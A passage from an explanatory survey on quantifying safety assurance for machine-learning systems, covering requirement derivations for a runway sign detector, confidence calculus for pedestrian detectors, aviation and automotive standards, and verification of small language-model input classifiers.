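Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, which fits if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back. The limit allows one missed sign in 5,000. An airline with 1,000 flights a day could expect the system to miss a sign every two or three days. This would usually have no consequences because the pilots would see the sign.

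Pai keeps these numbers so that his results can be compared with the earlier ones, but he changes the tree in two ways. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Pai calls it a malfunction because it can happen when all the equipment is running. He also enters the network's misses as a basic cause with its own probability, although standard practice does this only for hardware.

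### From a sign to a single frame

The system judges each sign from 12 frames. Pai takes this number from the earlier study and lists the quantities behind it, so we can roughly reconstruct it. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 15.43 meters per second covers 46 meters during the pilot's 3-second reaction time. Braking at 6 meters per second squared takes another 20 meters. The system has to detect signs from 85 meters away, which leaves about 19 meters, or 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 frames at ten frames per second. If a wet surface halved the deceleration, no time would be left.

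The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 frames, in any order. It therefore overlooks the sign if seven or more frames are misses. Suppose the network misses the sign in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The probability of exactly i misses is C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of 12. The probability of overlooking the sign is the sum of these terms for i from 7 to 12. For p = 0.1, the sum begins

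792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0000468
495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 0.0000032

and the other four terms add about 0.0000002. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

| Miss rate per frame | Probability of overlooking the sign | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 times lower |
| 0.1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 times lower |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | equal |
| 0.15 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 times higher |
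| 0.2 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 20 times higher |

The largest tolerable miss rate is therefore about 0.124. Pai requires 0.1, which leaves some margin.

The allowed miss rate depends heavily on how many detections are needed to confirm a sign. The network could miss the sign in 17% of frames if five detections were enough, but in only 8% if seven were required. Pai considered five, six and seven, and chose six. The safety objective does not determine this choice, because requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely, and the calculation does not include them.

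Pai also requires the share of misses among the 12 frames to be at most 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This limit, which allows at most two misses, is hard to reconcile with the rest. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more frames in 11% of cases, and the system would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

### How many test images

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far a miss rate measured on a sample is likely to be from the true one. For n independent test images,

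P(the measured and true rates differ by more than t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α, the statistical error level, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/α) / (2t²).

Pai takes α = 0.001 and sets t to half the gap between the tolerable rate and the required one, (0.124 − 0.1)/2 = 0.012. Dividing ln 2,000 (7.601) by 2t² (0.000288) shows that n must be at least 26,393. If the network misses at most 10% of that many test images, we can say with 99.9% confidence that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, which is below the tolerable 12.4%.

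Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, so it overestimates the number of images needed. Pai notes that a normal approximation would require fewer. At the same tolerance, it would require about 7,000. Keeping Hoeffding's inequality but using the whole gap of 0.024 as t would reduce the number to about 6,600.

Neither α nor the factor of one half follows from the safety objective. Pai chose α to match the objective's order of magnitude, although α concerns errors in testing and the objective concerns missed signs in use. A better basis for α would be the harm that could result from approving a network that misses too many signs.

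### When twelve frames fail together

The binomial sum assumes that a miss in one frame doesn't change the probability of a miss in the next. Pai acknowledges that this is false. The frames are about a tenth of a second apart, and the aircraft moves only 1.5 meters between them. Fog, low sun, a dirty lens or a faded sign would affect all 12 frames.

In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign either in every frame or in none. With a miss rate of 0.1, the system would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

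A much weaker connection between frames is enough to exceed the limit. Suppose that the light is poor in 2% of approaches and the network misses half the frames in those, while it misses about 9.2% in the other 98%. Suppose also that the frames within each approach are independent. The overall miss rate is still 0.1, but in poor light the probability of seven or more misses is 39%. The system therefore overlooks about 0.8% of all signs, which is 39 times the limit. It would stay within the limit only if poor light affected fewer than about one in 2,000 approaches.

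We can also derive a limit without assuming anything about how the frames are related. With a miss rate of p, the average number of misses per sign is 12p. Each overlooked sign has at least seven misses, so the system overlooks at most a fraction 12p/7 of signs. This fraction is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is below about 0.00012, which is roughly 1,000 times stricter than the limit of 0.124.

The effect of the assumption is even clearer for stricter objectives. According to *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes a related system, a version that could brake automatically might need level C, the level for major failures, and one that steered the aircraft by itself might need level B or A. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, gives the same levels for its three versions.

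If we repeat Pai's calculation with the limit for major failures, which is 100 times stricter than the original limit, the tolerable miss rate only falls from 0.124 to 0.06. With the limit for catastrophic failures, which is a million times stricter than the original, it is still 0.016. A network that misses the sign in one frame out of 60 would be good enough for a function whose failure could kill everyone on board. The independence assumption is the reason for this unbelievable result.

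### Setting a requirement and checking it

Pai gives two replies to this objection. He says the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", since he derived them from it. He also says the binomial model is only for setting the requirements and should not be used to verify them. Testers must check the finished system on realistic sequences of related frames.

The first reply fails because the derivation itself assumes independence. Pai argues that random behavior lies between perfect behavior and consistent failure, so requirements based on it describe the worst tolerable case. But a real network's behavior can lie between random behavior and consistent failure, as in the example with poor light. Such a network would meet the required miss rate of 0.1 per frame but violate the safety objective.

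The second reply is much better. The first of Pai's ten requirements sets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for overlooking a sign. If testers check this limit on real approaches, how the frames are related no longer matters. However, this check then provides the safety guarantee, and the limit per frame becomes only a target for the developers. Meeting that target isn't even necessary, because a network that detected the sign in every second frame would have a miss rate of 0.5 per frame, but the system would still confirm every sign.

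Checking the first requirement directly takes a lot of data, but not much more than Pai already asks for. By the formula for failure-free trials in the first section, about 15,000 approaches without an overlooked sign would be enough for 95% confidence, and about 34,500 for 99.9%. Pai's 26,393 images must be independent, so they should come from nearly as many separate approaches. With similar effort, a developer could test the requirement itself. However, a good system may fail this test. A system that overlooks one sign in 20,000, four times better than required, has only an 18% chance of completing 34,500 approaches without a failure. Allowing a few failures would let good systems pass more often, but the test would need more approaches.

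Another approach is to model how each moment depends on the last. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) does this for an unmanned aircraft that uses a network to follow the centerline of a runway. The property required the aircraft to stay within 2 meters of the line, a limit that came from interviews with professional pilots. The model estimates the probability of each possible position from the previous position, the network's previous outputs and the current image. It also includes a detector for unusual images and gives less weight to the images it flags. A similar model could represent poor light that lasts through all 12 frames. But the paper's probabilities came from simulated taxiing, so its model can't account for failures that the simulator doesn't produce.

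### What the derivation leaves out

Pai writes that the requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for false alarms. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 10% of frames that contain none, again independently. The probability of six or more false detections in 12 frames is then 0.05%. Ten minutes of taxiing at ten frames per second contain 500 separate groups of 12 frames, so the probability of at least one false alarm is about 24%. Pilots who get a false warning on about one taxi in four may start to ignore the real ones. A false alarm is also a malfunction of the warning, so it needs a share of the same safety objective.

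The derivation also assumes a working, well-calibrated camera, no lookalike signs, no transmission errors and no tampering with the images. Pai leaves robustness for later work, but suggests counting failures caused by disturbed or abnormal images as part of the miss rate, with one share of the 0.124 for them and the rest for ordinary mistakes. Pai does not yet say how to divide it. This approach would connect robustness to a safety objective, a connection that the usual perturbation radii lack. It requires knowing how often each disturbance occurs, so it would suit rain and sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

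### Why an earlier study allowed 0.19

Dmitriev and colleagues started from the same objective, allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per frame and required only five detections. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, while acknowledging that a binomial one is more precise. With these values, the binomial sum gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of overlooking a sign, which is twice the limit.

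The choice of distribution accounts for only a small part of the difference between 0.19 and 0.1. The binomial sum lowers the tolerable miss rate from 0.19 to about 0.17, the sixth detection lowers it to 0.124, and Pai's margin lowers it to 0.1. Two careful analyses of the same system can therefore arrive at tolerable rates that differ by nearly a factor of two before any network is tested, and both analyses rest on the same doubtful assumption about the frames.

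### Guidance from aviation authorities

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for the kind of link that Pai provides. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA says that where the safety assessment needs numbers, a network's performance measures should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure. It also says developers should allow a margin for the gap between results on known data and results in use. *AI Safety* (2025), a helicopter conference paper, proposes such a link for binary classifiers.

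EASA acknowledges that it is difficult to connect machine learning probabilities with safety analysis, and warns that the error measures are averages. It recommends looking for conditions where errors concentrate, which could identify approaches in poor light as one such condition. For systems that duplicate a function to make it more reliable, it wants developers to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. The 12 frames duplicate detection in a similar way, over time, and would probably fail that check.

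For now, EASA accepts machine learning only at level C or below, and a developer can't use the other items inside the machine-learning component to justify a lower level for one of them. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, with comments due by August 12 (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

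The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early one, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision, so that the company and the FAA could work out, at little risk, what evidence to require. The FAA approved the agreed method in a document specific to that project. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favors small steps like this and limits the first approvals to networks that stop learning before they enter service. In a later report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply a more general approach, based on arguments about a system's overall properties, to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway.

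Manufacturers, authorities and universities are also writing a standard through a joint committee of the US-based SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers networks trained in advance on labeled examples, again only up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE lists a target of June 2027 for a supporting document.

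The committee's presentation contains two positions that are hard to combine. The first is the traditional view that a finished network is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The second is much closer to Pai's approach and equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. Pai, who has contributed to the committee's work, expects developers will have to give networks both a level and a failure limit. At level C, that limit would normally be the one for major failures. A convincing derivation would have to account for frames that fail together.

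## Pedestrian detection: confidence measured as reduced uncertainty

Pai could say exactly what the runway network had to find, because "no entry" signs all look much the same. But pedestrians push bicycles, carry umbrellas and step out from behind parked cars, and nobody can list every form they take. A measured detection rate is therefore only part of the case that a car is safe, and an assessor also has to decide how far to trust that rate.

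Engineers call this problem *assurance*. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim about the system. Developers set out those grounds in an *assurance argument*, which breaks a top claim such as "the car avoids pedestrians" into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, group the reasons for doubt by source. Traffic is unpredictable, sensors and test data give an incomplete picture of it, and the network may react to new inputs in unexpected ways. The safety argument can also be weak, for example if the evidence isn't relevant to the claim. For a pedestrian detector, they note that developers can define "pedestrian" only in words. They suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, and limiting where it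 may drive. A confidence interval removes little of this doubt, because it assumes that the test images are representative of real streets.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic is a calculus for incomplete evidence. It turns r successes and s failures into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + W)
disbelief = s/(r + s + W)
uncertainty u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the *prior weight*, usually 2, and it determines how much evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. Confidence is 1 − u.

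Each set of numbers also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is. Its parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, where a is the *base rate*, the success rate assumed before there is any evidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that with the usual choices of W = 2 and a = 0.5, every success rate is equally likely at the start. The best single estimate is then (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

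| Detections | Misses | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Confidence | 95% range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 98 | 2 | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 40% to 60% |
| 980 | 20 | 0.978 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 96.9% to 98.7% |

Because u depends only on the number of trials, a detector that misses half of all pedestrians gets the same confidence as one that misses 2%, if both are tested the same number of times. Confidence measures how much is known about the detector, not how safe it is. Requiring a confidence of 0.99 only amounts to requiring 198 trials.

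A threshold therefore has to cover both the detection rate and the uncertainty. A developer could require an estimated rate of at least 0.95 and an uncertainty of at most 0.01. The detector with 98 detections and 2 misses would meet the first condition but not the second. A single condition on the Beta distribution can serve the same purpose, such as a 95% probability that the true rate is above 0.95. The same detector would fail this condition too, because the probability is 89%.

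The confidence also depends on the choice of W. With W = 10, the same 100 trials would give a confidence of 0.91 instead of 0.98. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, say that the right value of W depends on the application.

### Lowering a measured rate to allow for doubts

Ordinary Bayesian statistics would give the same ranges as the table. Subjective logic adds rules for combining opinions, including one called *trust discounting*. If an assessor only partly trusts a measurement, the rule multiplies the belief and disbelief based on that measurement by the assessor's belief that it is trustworthy, and counts the rest as uncertainty.

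Herd and Burton tried this on a network that recognizes German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 97.9%. They give a 95% range of 95.6% to 99.1%, but those limits fit a 99% range. The 95% range is about 96.2% to 98.9%. They then discounted the result for imperfect calibration, because the network's scores did not exactly match how often it was right. This widened the range to between 94.0% and 99.4%, and they recommend assuming a detection rate of at most 94%. They also discounted it for combinations of weather, light and road surface missing from the data. If 10% of the combinations were missing, the lower limit fell to 70%.

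Allowing for missing conditions makes sense, but the discount for calibration is harder to defend, because the network found 470 signs whether or not its scores were well calibrated. Herd and Burton acknowledge that more experiments are needed to find out how well the discounted ranges capture the real statistical uncertainty.

### CUBICS: separate estimates for weather and light

A single detection rate can also hide conditions in which the detector does badly. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into *situations*, such as a rainy night, and keeps separate counts for each. When the situation is uncertain, it splits the evidence by probability. For example, if the probability of rain during a miss was 0.8, the miss adds 0.8 to the count of misses in rain and 0.2 to the count in dry weather.

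They first simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the method recovered those rates. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. For a more realistic test, they trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images labeled with the weather and time of day. They then counted detections and misses in 10,000 validation images, treating each labeled person as one trial.

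| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 | 65% to 66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 64% to 66% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 | 53% to 63% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 | 10% to 44% |

The pooled rate is a fair average, but it contains almost no information about fog at dawn or dusk, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in those conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp list this as a situation where performance looks adequate but the evidence is thin. Their numbers show worse performance than this suggests, since the whole 95% range for these 22 people lies below the pooled rate. But the 22 people may come from only a few photographs, in which case they are not independent trials and the range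 should be wider.

The 65% detection rate includes distant and mostly hidden people, and each person appears in many frames, so the rate doesn't mean that a car would fail to detect a third of the pedestrians in its path. Herd, Kelly and Trapp say that some misses matter more than others, but their method counts them all equally.

They also combined the separate estimates into an overall one, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. The detection rate stayed at 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as high. They take this as a sign that pooling makes people overconfident.

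However, much of the increase comes from the arithmetic of dividing the trials into groups. A single group of 1,000 trials has an uncertainty of about 0.002. If we divide it into ten groups of 100, each group has an uncertainty of about 0.02, and so does their average, because W is added ten times instead of once. Dividing the trials by five kinds of weather and three kinds of light would likewise raise the uncertainty about 15-fold, even if the detector worked equally well in all 15 combinations. The overall confidence is also still 99.8%, even though the detector misses a third of the labeled people.

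The separate estimates are more useful than the overall one because a developer can use them to decide where to collect more data or restrict driving. They also show how much each result depends on the prior. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear days only from 64.99% to 65.03%, but moved the one for foggy dawns and dusks from 21.7% to 28.3%. In an extreme case, the data contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw detection rate is zero, while the method gives an estimate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which shows that almost nothing is known about detection in those conditions.

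Mislabeled weather is a bigger problem than the choice of prior. Herd, Kelly and Trapp reassigned up to half of the clear-day evidence to harder situations and concluded that the method is robust to moderate errors. But by their formulas, moving just 1% of the clear-day evidence into foggy dawns and dusks would raise the estimate there from 25% to about 51%. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the wrong estimate look better supported than the correct one.

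The method also needs a manageable number of situations. Ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 combinations, most of them with little or no data. Dangers that nobody thought of would not appear in any combination.

### Carrying confidence through a safety argument

A detection rate is one piece of evidence among many. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate confidence in the top claim from the opinions about everything below it.

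In their example, the top claim requires both claim A, that a hazard has been dealt with, and claim B, which holds if either of two safety measures works. They also assign an opinion to each step of reasoning. If the premise is true, belief in the conclusion is 0.95 and uncertainty is 0.05. If the premise is false, the conclusion is false.

| Item | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
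| Evidence for claim A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Claim A | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Evidence for the first measure | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence for the second measure | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Claim B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Top claim | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Two steps separate claim A from its evidence, and each one multiplies the belief by 0.95. For claim B, the first step lowers the beliefs in the two measures to 0.76 and 0.57. The belief that at least one works is 0.76 + 0.57 − 0.76 × 0.57, or about 0.90, and a second step brings it down to 0.85. Belief in the top claim is lower than belief in either A or B because the top claim requires both to be true.

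A calculation like this can show which part of an argument is weakest. Here, a second line of support for claim A has no evidence yet, so adding some would be an obvious improvement. But the result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Even if all the evidence were certain, belief in the top claim would be only 0.86 (0.95³), because each of the three steps in between multiplies it by 0.95. Ten steps would reduce it to 0.60. A team that divides its reasoning into small steps would therefore get a lower score than one that makes the same argument in one step.

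Herd and colleagues chose 0.95 for illustration. With 0.90, the belief of 0.86 would fall to 0.73. They advise revising the argument until confidence is satisfactory, but don't say what level is satisfactory. They also warn that several of the rules require independent evidence, which is often unavailable because different measurements use the same data set or network.

Another mistake is to treat a detector's success rate in tests as the degree of belief in any claim about its performance. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues studied a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, and turned these counts directly into an opinion with a belief of 0.956. That is a reasonable degree of belief that the detector will find the next cone, but it is far too high for the claim that the detector finds at least 99% of cones. A detector that good would miss about 24 of the 2,440, so 106 misses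 are strong evidence against the claim. An assessor should first use the Beta distribution to calculate the probability that the detection rate meets the requirement, and then use that probability in the argument.

The same team also updates confidence while the system is running. Their monitor checks ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence grows slowly while there are no violations and drops as soon as one occurs. The team deliberately departs from Bayes' rule to get a quick warning, so the resulting number is better read as an alarm level than as a probability.

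### Bayesian estimates with cautious priors

Other researchers still use Bayes' rule but don't require the assessor to specify a full prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the cautious treatment of priors mentioned in the first section, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and the analysis uses the least favorable prior consistent with that belief.

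*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains the appeal of this approach: an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, but can often defend one statement of this kind. Suppose the failure limit p\* is 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that the true failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The least favorable prior puts 90% on exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is

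0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 trials, compared with about 30,000 for the test without a prior in the first section. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that such a reduction could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible. But the assessor has to start with some confidence that the failure probability is below a stricter bound than the limit. If the assessor were 90% sure only that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, the least favorable prior would put all the probability at or just above that value, and no number of failure-free trials would raise the assessor's confidence above 90%.

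In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose basing the initial belief on evidence from development, such as robustness proofs, then strengthening it with data from use. They warn that a uniform prior can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. The usual settings of subjective logic imply a uniform prior. This prior gives very little weight to failure rates just above the limit, which are the hardest to rule out. With it, 30,000 trials without a failure give a 95% probability of meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000, whereas the more skeptical assessor in the first section reached only 69%.

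A cautious prior doesn't make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Suppose it fails once after a long failure-free run. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further failure-free decisions restores the assessor's 95% confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, the assessor may never regain that confidence, because the least favorable prior assumes that a good monitor never fails in that way.

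The second result is extreme, and it disappears if the assessor accepts that even a good monitor has some tiny chance of each type of failure. Still, the comparison shows that leaving out detail can make a conclusion more optimistic, even when the method is meant to be conservative. For a pedestrian detector, the log should at least list missed people separately from false alarms.

### Counting doubts, or declining to calculate

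*Eliminative argument* starts from reasons to doubt a claim instead of evidence for it. The team lists the doubts and tries to remove them one by one. Herd and Burton describe a version by John Goodenough and colleagues in which removing three out of five doubts gives a confidence of 3/5. This score is a count, not a 60% probability that the claim is true. Either of the two remaining doubts could be enough to show that the claim is false. A team could also raise the score to 8/10 by adding five trivial doubts and removing them all. The list is more useful than the score because a reviewer can see from it which doubts remain.

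Many practitioners prefer not to calculate confidence. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) found that many knew about quantitative methods but that these had rarely been used on real projects. The reasons included doubts about the results, the large number of inputs required, and the difficulty of explaining a score to a regulator. Some also felt that a single number loses information. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), only one of the 19 people interviewed had a positive opinion of such methods. That person had used Bayesian networks, which link uncertain claims by probabilities, and had found that experts could supply useful inputs.

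The most serious objection is that the inputs are often guesses by experts. A formula can turn several guesses into a precise-looking result without making any of them more accurate. In a review, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway concluded that quantitative methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Burton and Herd also accept that the methods depend on subjective judgment.

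Salako and Muhammad reply that formal procedures for questioning experts can make their judgments more transparent and less biased, even though no prior is objectively correct. They cite US nuclear risk assessments that used such procedures where data were lacking. If experts disagree, the assessor can repeat the calculation with each defensible value and see whether the conclusion changes. The developers of Assurance 2.0, another method for building safety arguments, expect that Graydon and Holloway's criticism does not apply to it.

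These replies justify using the calculations to compare arguments and find weak points, but not adopting a rule such as "approve the car if belief exceeds 0.9", because nobody has shown that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. A reviewer who approves an argument in words still makes similar guesses, but doesn't write them down.

### Targets for automated driving

Standards for cars leave most of the numbers to the manufacturer. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development has to be, much as software levels do in aviation.

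A pedestrian detector can miss someone even when its hardware and code have no faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. According to Burton and Herd, the standard requires acceptance criteria, such as accident rates, for each safety goal, and developers then divide these criteria among components, including the detector. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for hardware and software faults, to AI and gives guidance on building a convincing assurance argument.

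The accident rate of human drivers is the obvious benchmark. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. By the formula for tests without failures, a self-driving car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues mention a target of 100 times safer than the average driver, and showing that would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

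A target can also lose its meaning when people reuse it. Salako and Muhammad use 1.09 failures in 10 billion classifications as the development target for their monitor. The number appears to be a hundredth of the death rate for human driving, but that rate is per mile, while theirs is per classification. At 30 miles per hour and ten classifications a second, a car makes 1,200 classifications per mile. The monitor could then meet its target with a failure rate per mile about 12 times the human death rate, although most failures would not kill anyone. Salako and Muhammad say that their targets are only illustrative and not calibrated to hazard rates for the whole vehicle.

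Deriving a detection rate from an accident rate requires the same kind of allocation as for the runway signs and has similar problems. Adding a second sensor or network helps less than it seems to, because a person in dark clothes at night may be hard for both to detect. Zhao and colleagues call dividing a target between two such channels an open challenge. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) write that it is often unclear how to choose suitable target values for measures of a network's performance. CUBICS doesn't set a target value for pedestrian detection, so it can show that the detector does worse in fog than in sunshine, but not whether it is good enough in either.

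## Language models: what can be proved and what can only be estimated

Testers can count how often a pedestrian detector misses a person, but it is much harder to check whether a language model ever gives harmful advice. A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With fixed weights, the model is still a function, so the template "for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y" still applies, but X and Y are hard to write down.

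### Why text fits the usual properties badly

Local robustness assumes that nearby inputs mean the same thing. This is usually true of photographs, because a frog still looks like a frog after a tiny change to every pixel, but it can fail for text. Changing one letter turns "it is now safe to take this" into "it is not safe to take this", which means the opposite. Sentences with almost no words in common can also ask the same thing, as "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" do. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that similarity of meaning can be subjective and depend on context, so nobody can measure it exactly.

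Verifiers also rely on the values between inputs. Digital images are discrete, but a brightness of 100.5 still makes sense, so a verifier can treat brightness as continuous and cover a huge number of images in one calculation. But there is no token halfway between "now" and "not", and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that bounds based on continuous distances fit strings badly. Checking texts one by one is impossible too, because their number grows exponentially with length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

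Some properties of text avoid these problems. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues certified classifiers of film reviews against word swaps from a fixed list. If each of 100 words has five allowed substitutes, the property covers about 10⁷⁸ versions of one review. The input set X is then exact, but it covers only swaps on the list.

The output condition Y is no easier to state, because "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, a list of household chemicals that give off toxic gas when mixed could help one reader avoid making the gas and help another make it. Developers therefore replace "harmful" with something a program can check, such as a banned phrase, a class label or another model's rating, and any guarantee applies only to that substitute.

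### safeNLP: a box around each question

The 2026 verification competition included a text benchmark called safeNLP. It has two classifiers, one to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and one to recognize requests for medical advice. According to Ladner and colleagues, a verified classifier of this kind could screen inputs before they reach a larger model. A chatbot could then answer "Are you human?" with a fixed, human-written reply.

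The makers of the benchmark built each property in four steps:

1. A program generates variations of a sentence, including typos ("Are you a robt?"), repeated or reordered words, and rephrasings by a chatbot called Vicuna.
2. Sentence-BERT, an existing network with about 22 million parameters, helps turn each variation into a point with 30 coordinates.
3. The program draws the smallest box that contains all the points.
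4. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

The classifier has 128 ReLU neurons and about 4,200 parameters. Verification tools had 20 seconds for each of 1,080 boxes. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which maps each sentence to a point in the classifier's input space and has over 99.9% of the system's parameters.

A box is also a crude way to represent a meaning. With only two coordinates and two paraphrases, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box around them would also contain (1, 0), which might match no sentence or one with a different meaning. With 30 coordinates, a box has about a billion corners, but a handful of paraphrases determine its shape. A proof can therefore fail because of a point that no user could produce, and a real paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

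Casadio and colleagues measured both effects in earlier experiments. The table shows their results for medical questions, obtained with an ordinarily trained classifier and the verifier ERAN.

| Boxes | Share of boxes proved | Share of new paraphrases inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence (ε = 0.005) | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cube around each sentence (ε = 0.05) | 5.00% | 28.49% |
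| Box around each sentence's paraphrases | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around all the medical questions, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 0% | 37.13% |

The tiny cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 new paraphrases. The classifier therefore had almost no useful guarantee, and a developer who reported only that 98% of the boxes were proved would not reveal this.

Boxes around paraphrases are clearly better. Casadio and colleagues raised the share of boxes proved from 50% to 88% by training the classifier on such boxes and using the stronger verifier α,β-CROWN. But the 28.74% in the last column counts new paraphrases in any box, proved or not. If these paraphrases are spread evenly across the boxes, only about 25% of new paraphrases have a guarantee. For the robot questions, the best boxes contained 48% of new paraphrases, but the verifiers proved at most 45% of those boxes even after special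 training. Under the same assumption, at most about 22% of new paraphrases have a guarantee.

Even these figures are probably too favorable for real use, because similar programs produced the new paraphrases from the same sentences that the boxes surround. A user's own wording could easily be further from every box.

Paraphrases can also change meaning. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the system is human. If a proved box contains the second sentence, the proof guarantees a wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues accept such errors in a filter because an unnecessary refusal is less serious than a missed medical question. That is reasonable, but it makes the property one-sided. Like the constant classifier in the first section, a classifier that flagged every sentence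 would pass all 1,080 checks. Accuracy on ordinary sentences therefore matters too, and it was between 92% and 95% for the specially trained classifiers.

### How far proofs about transformers reach

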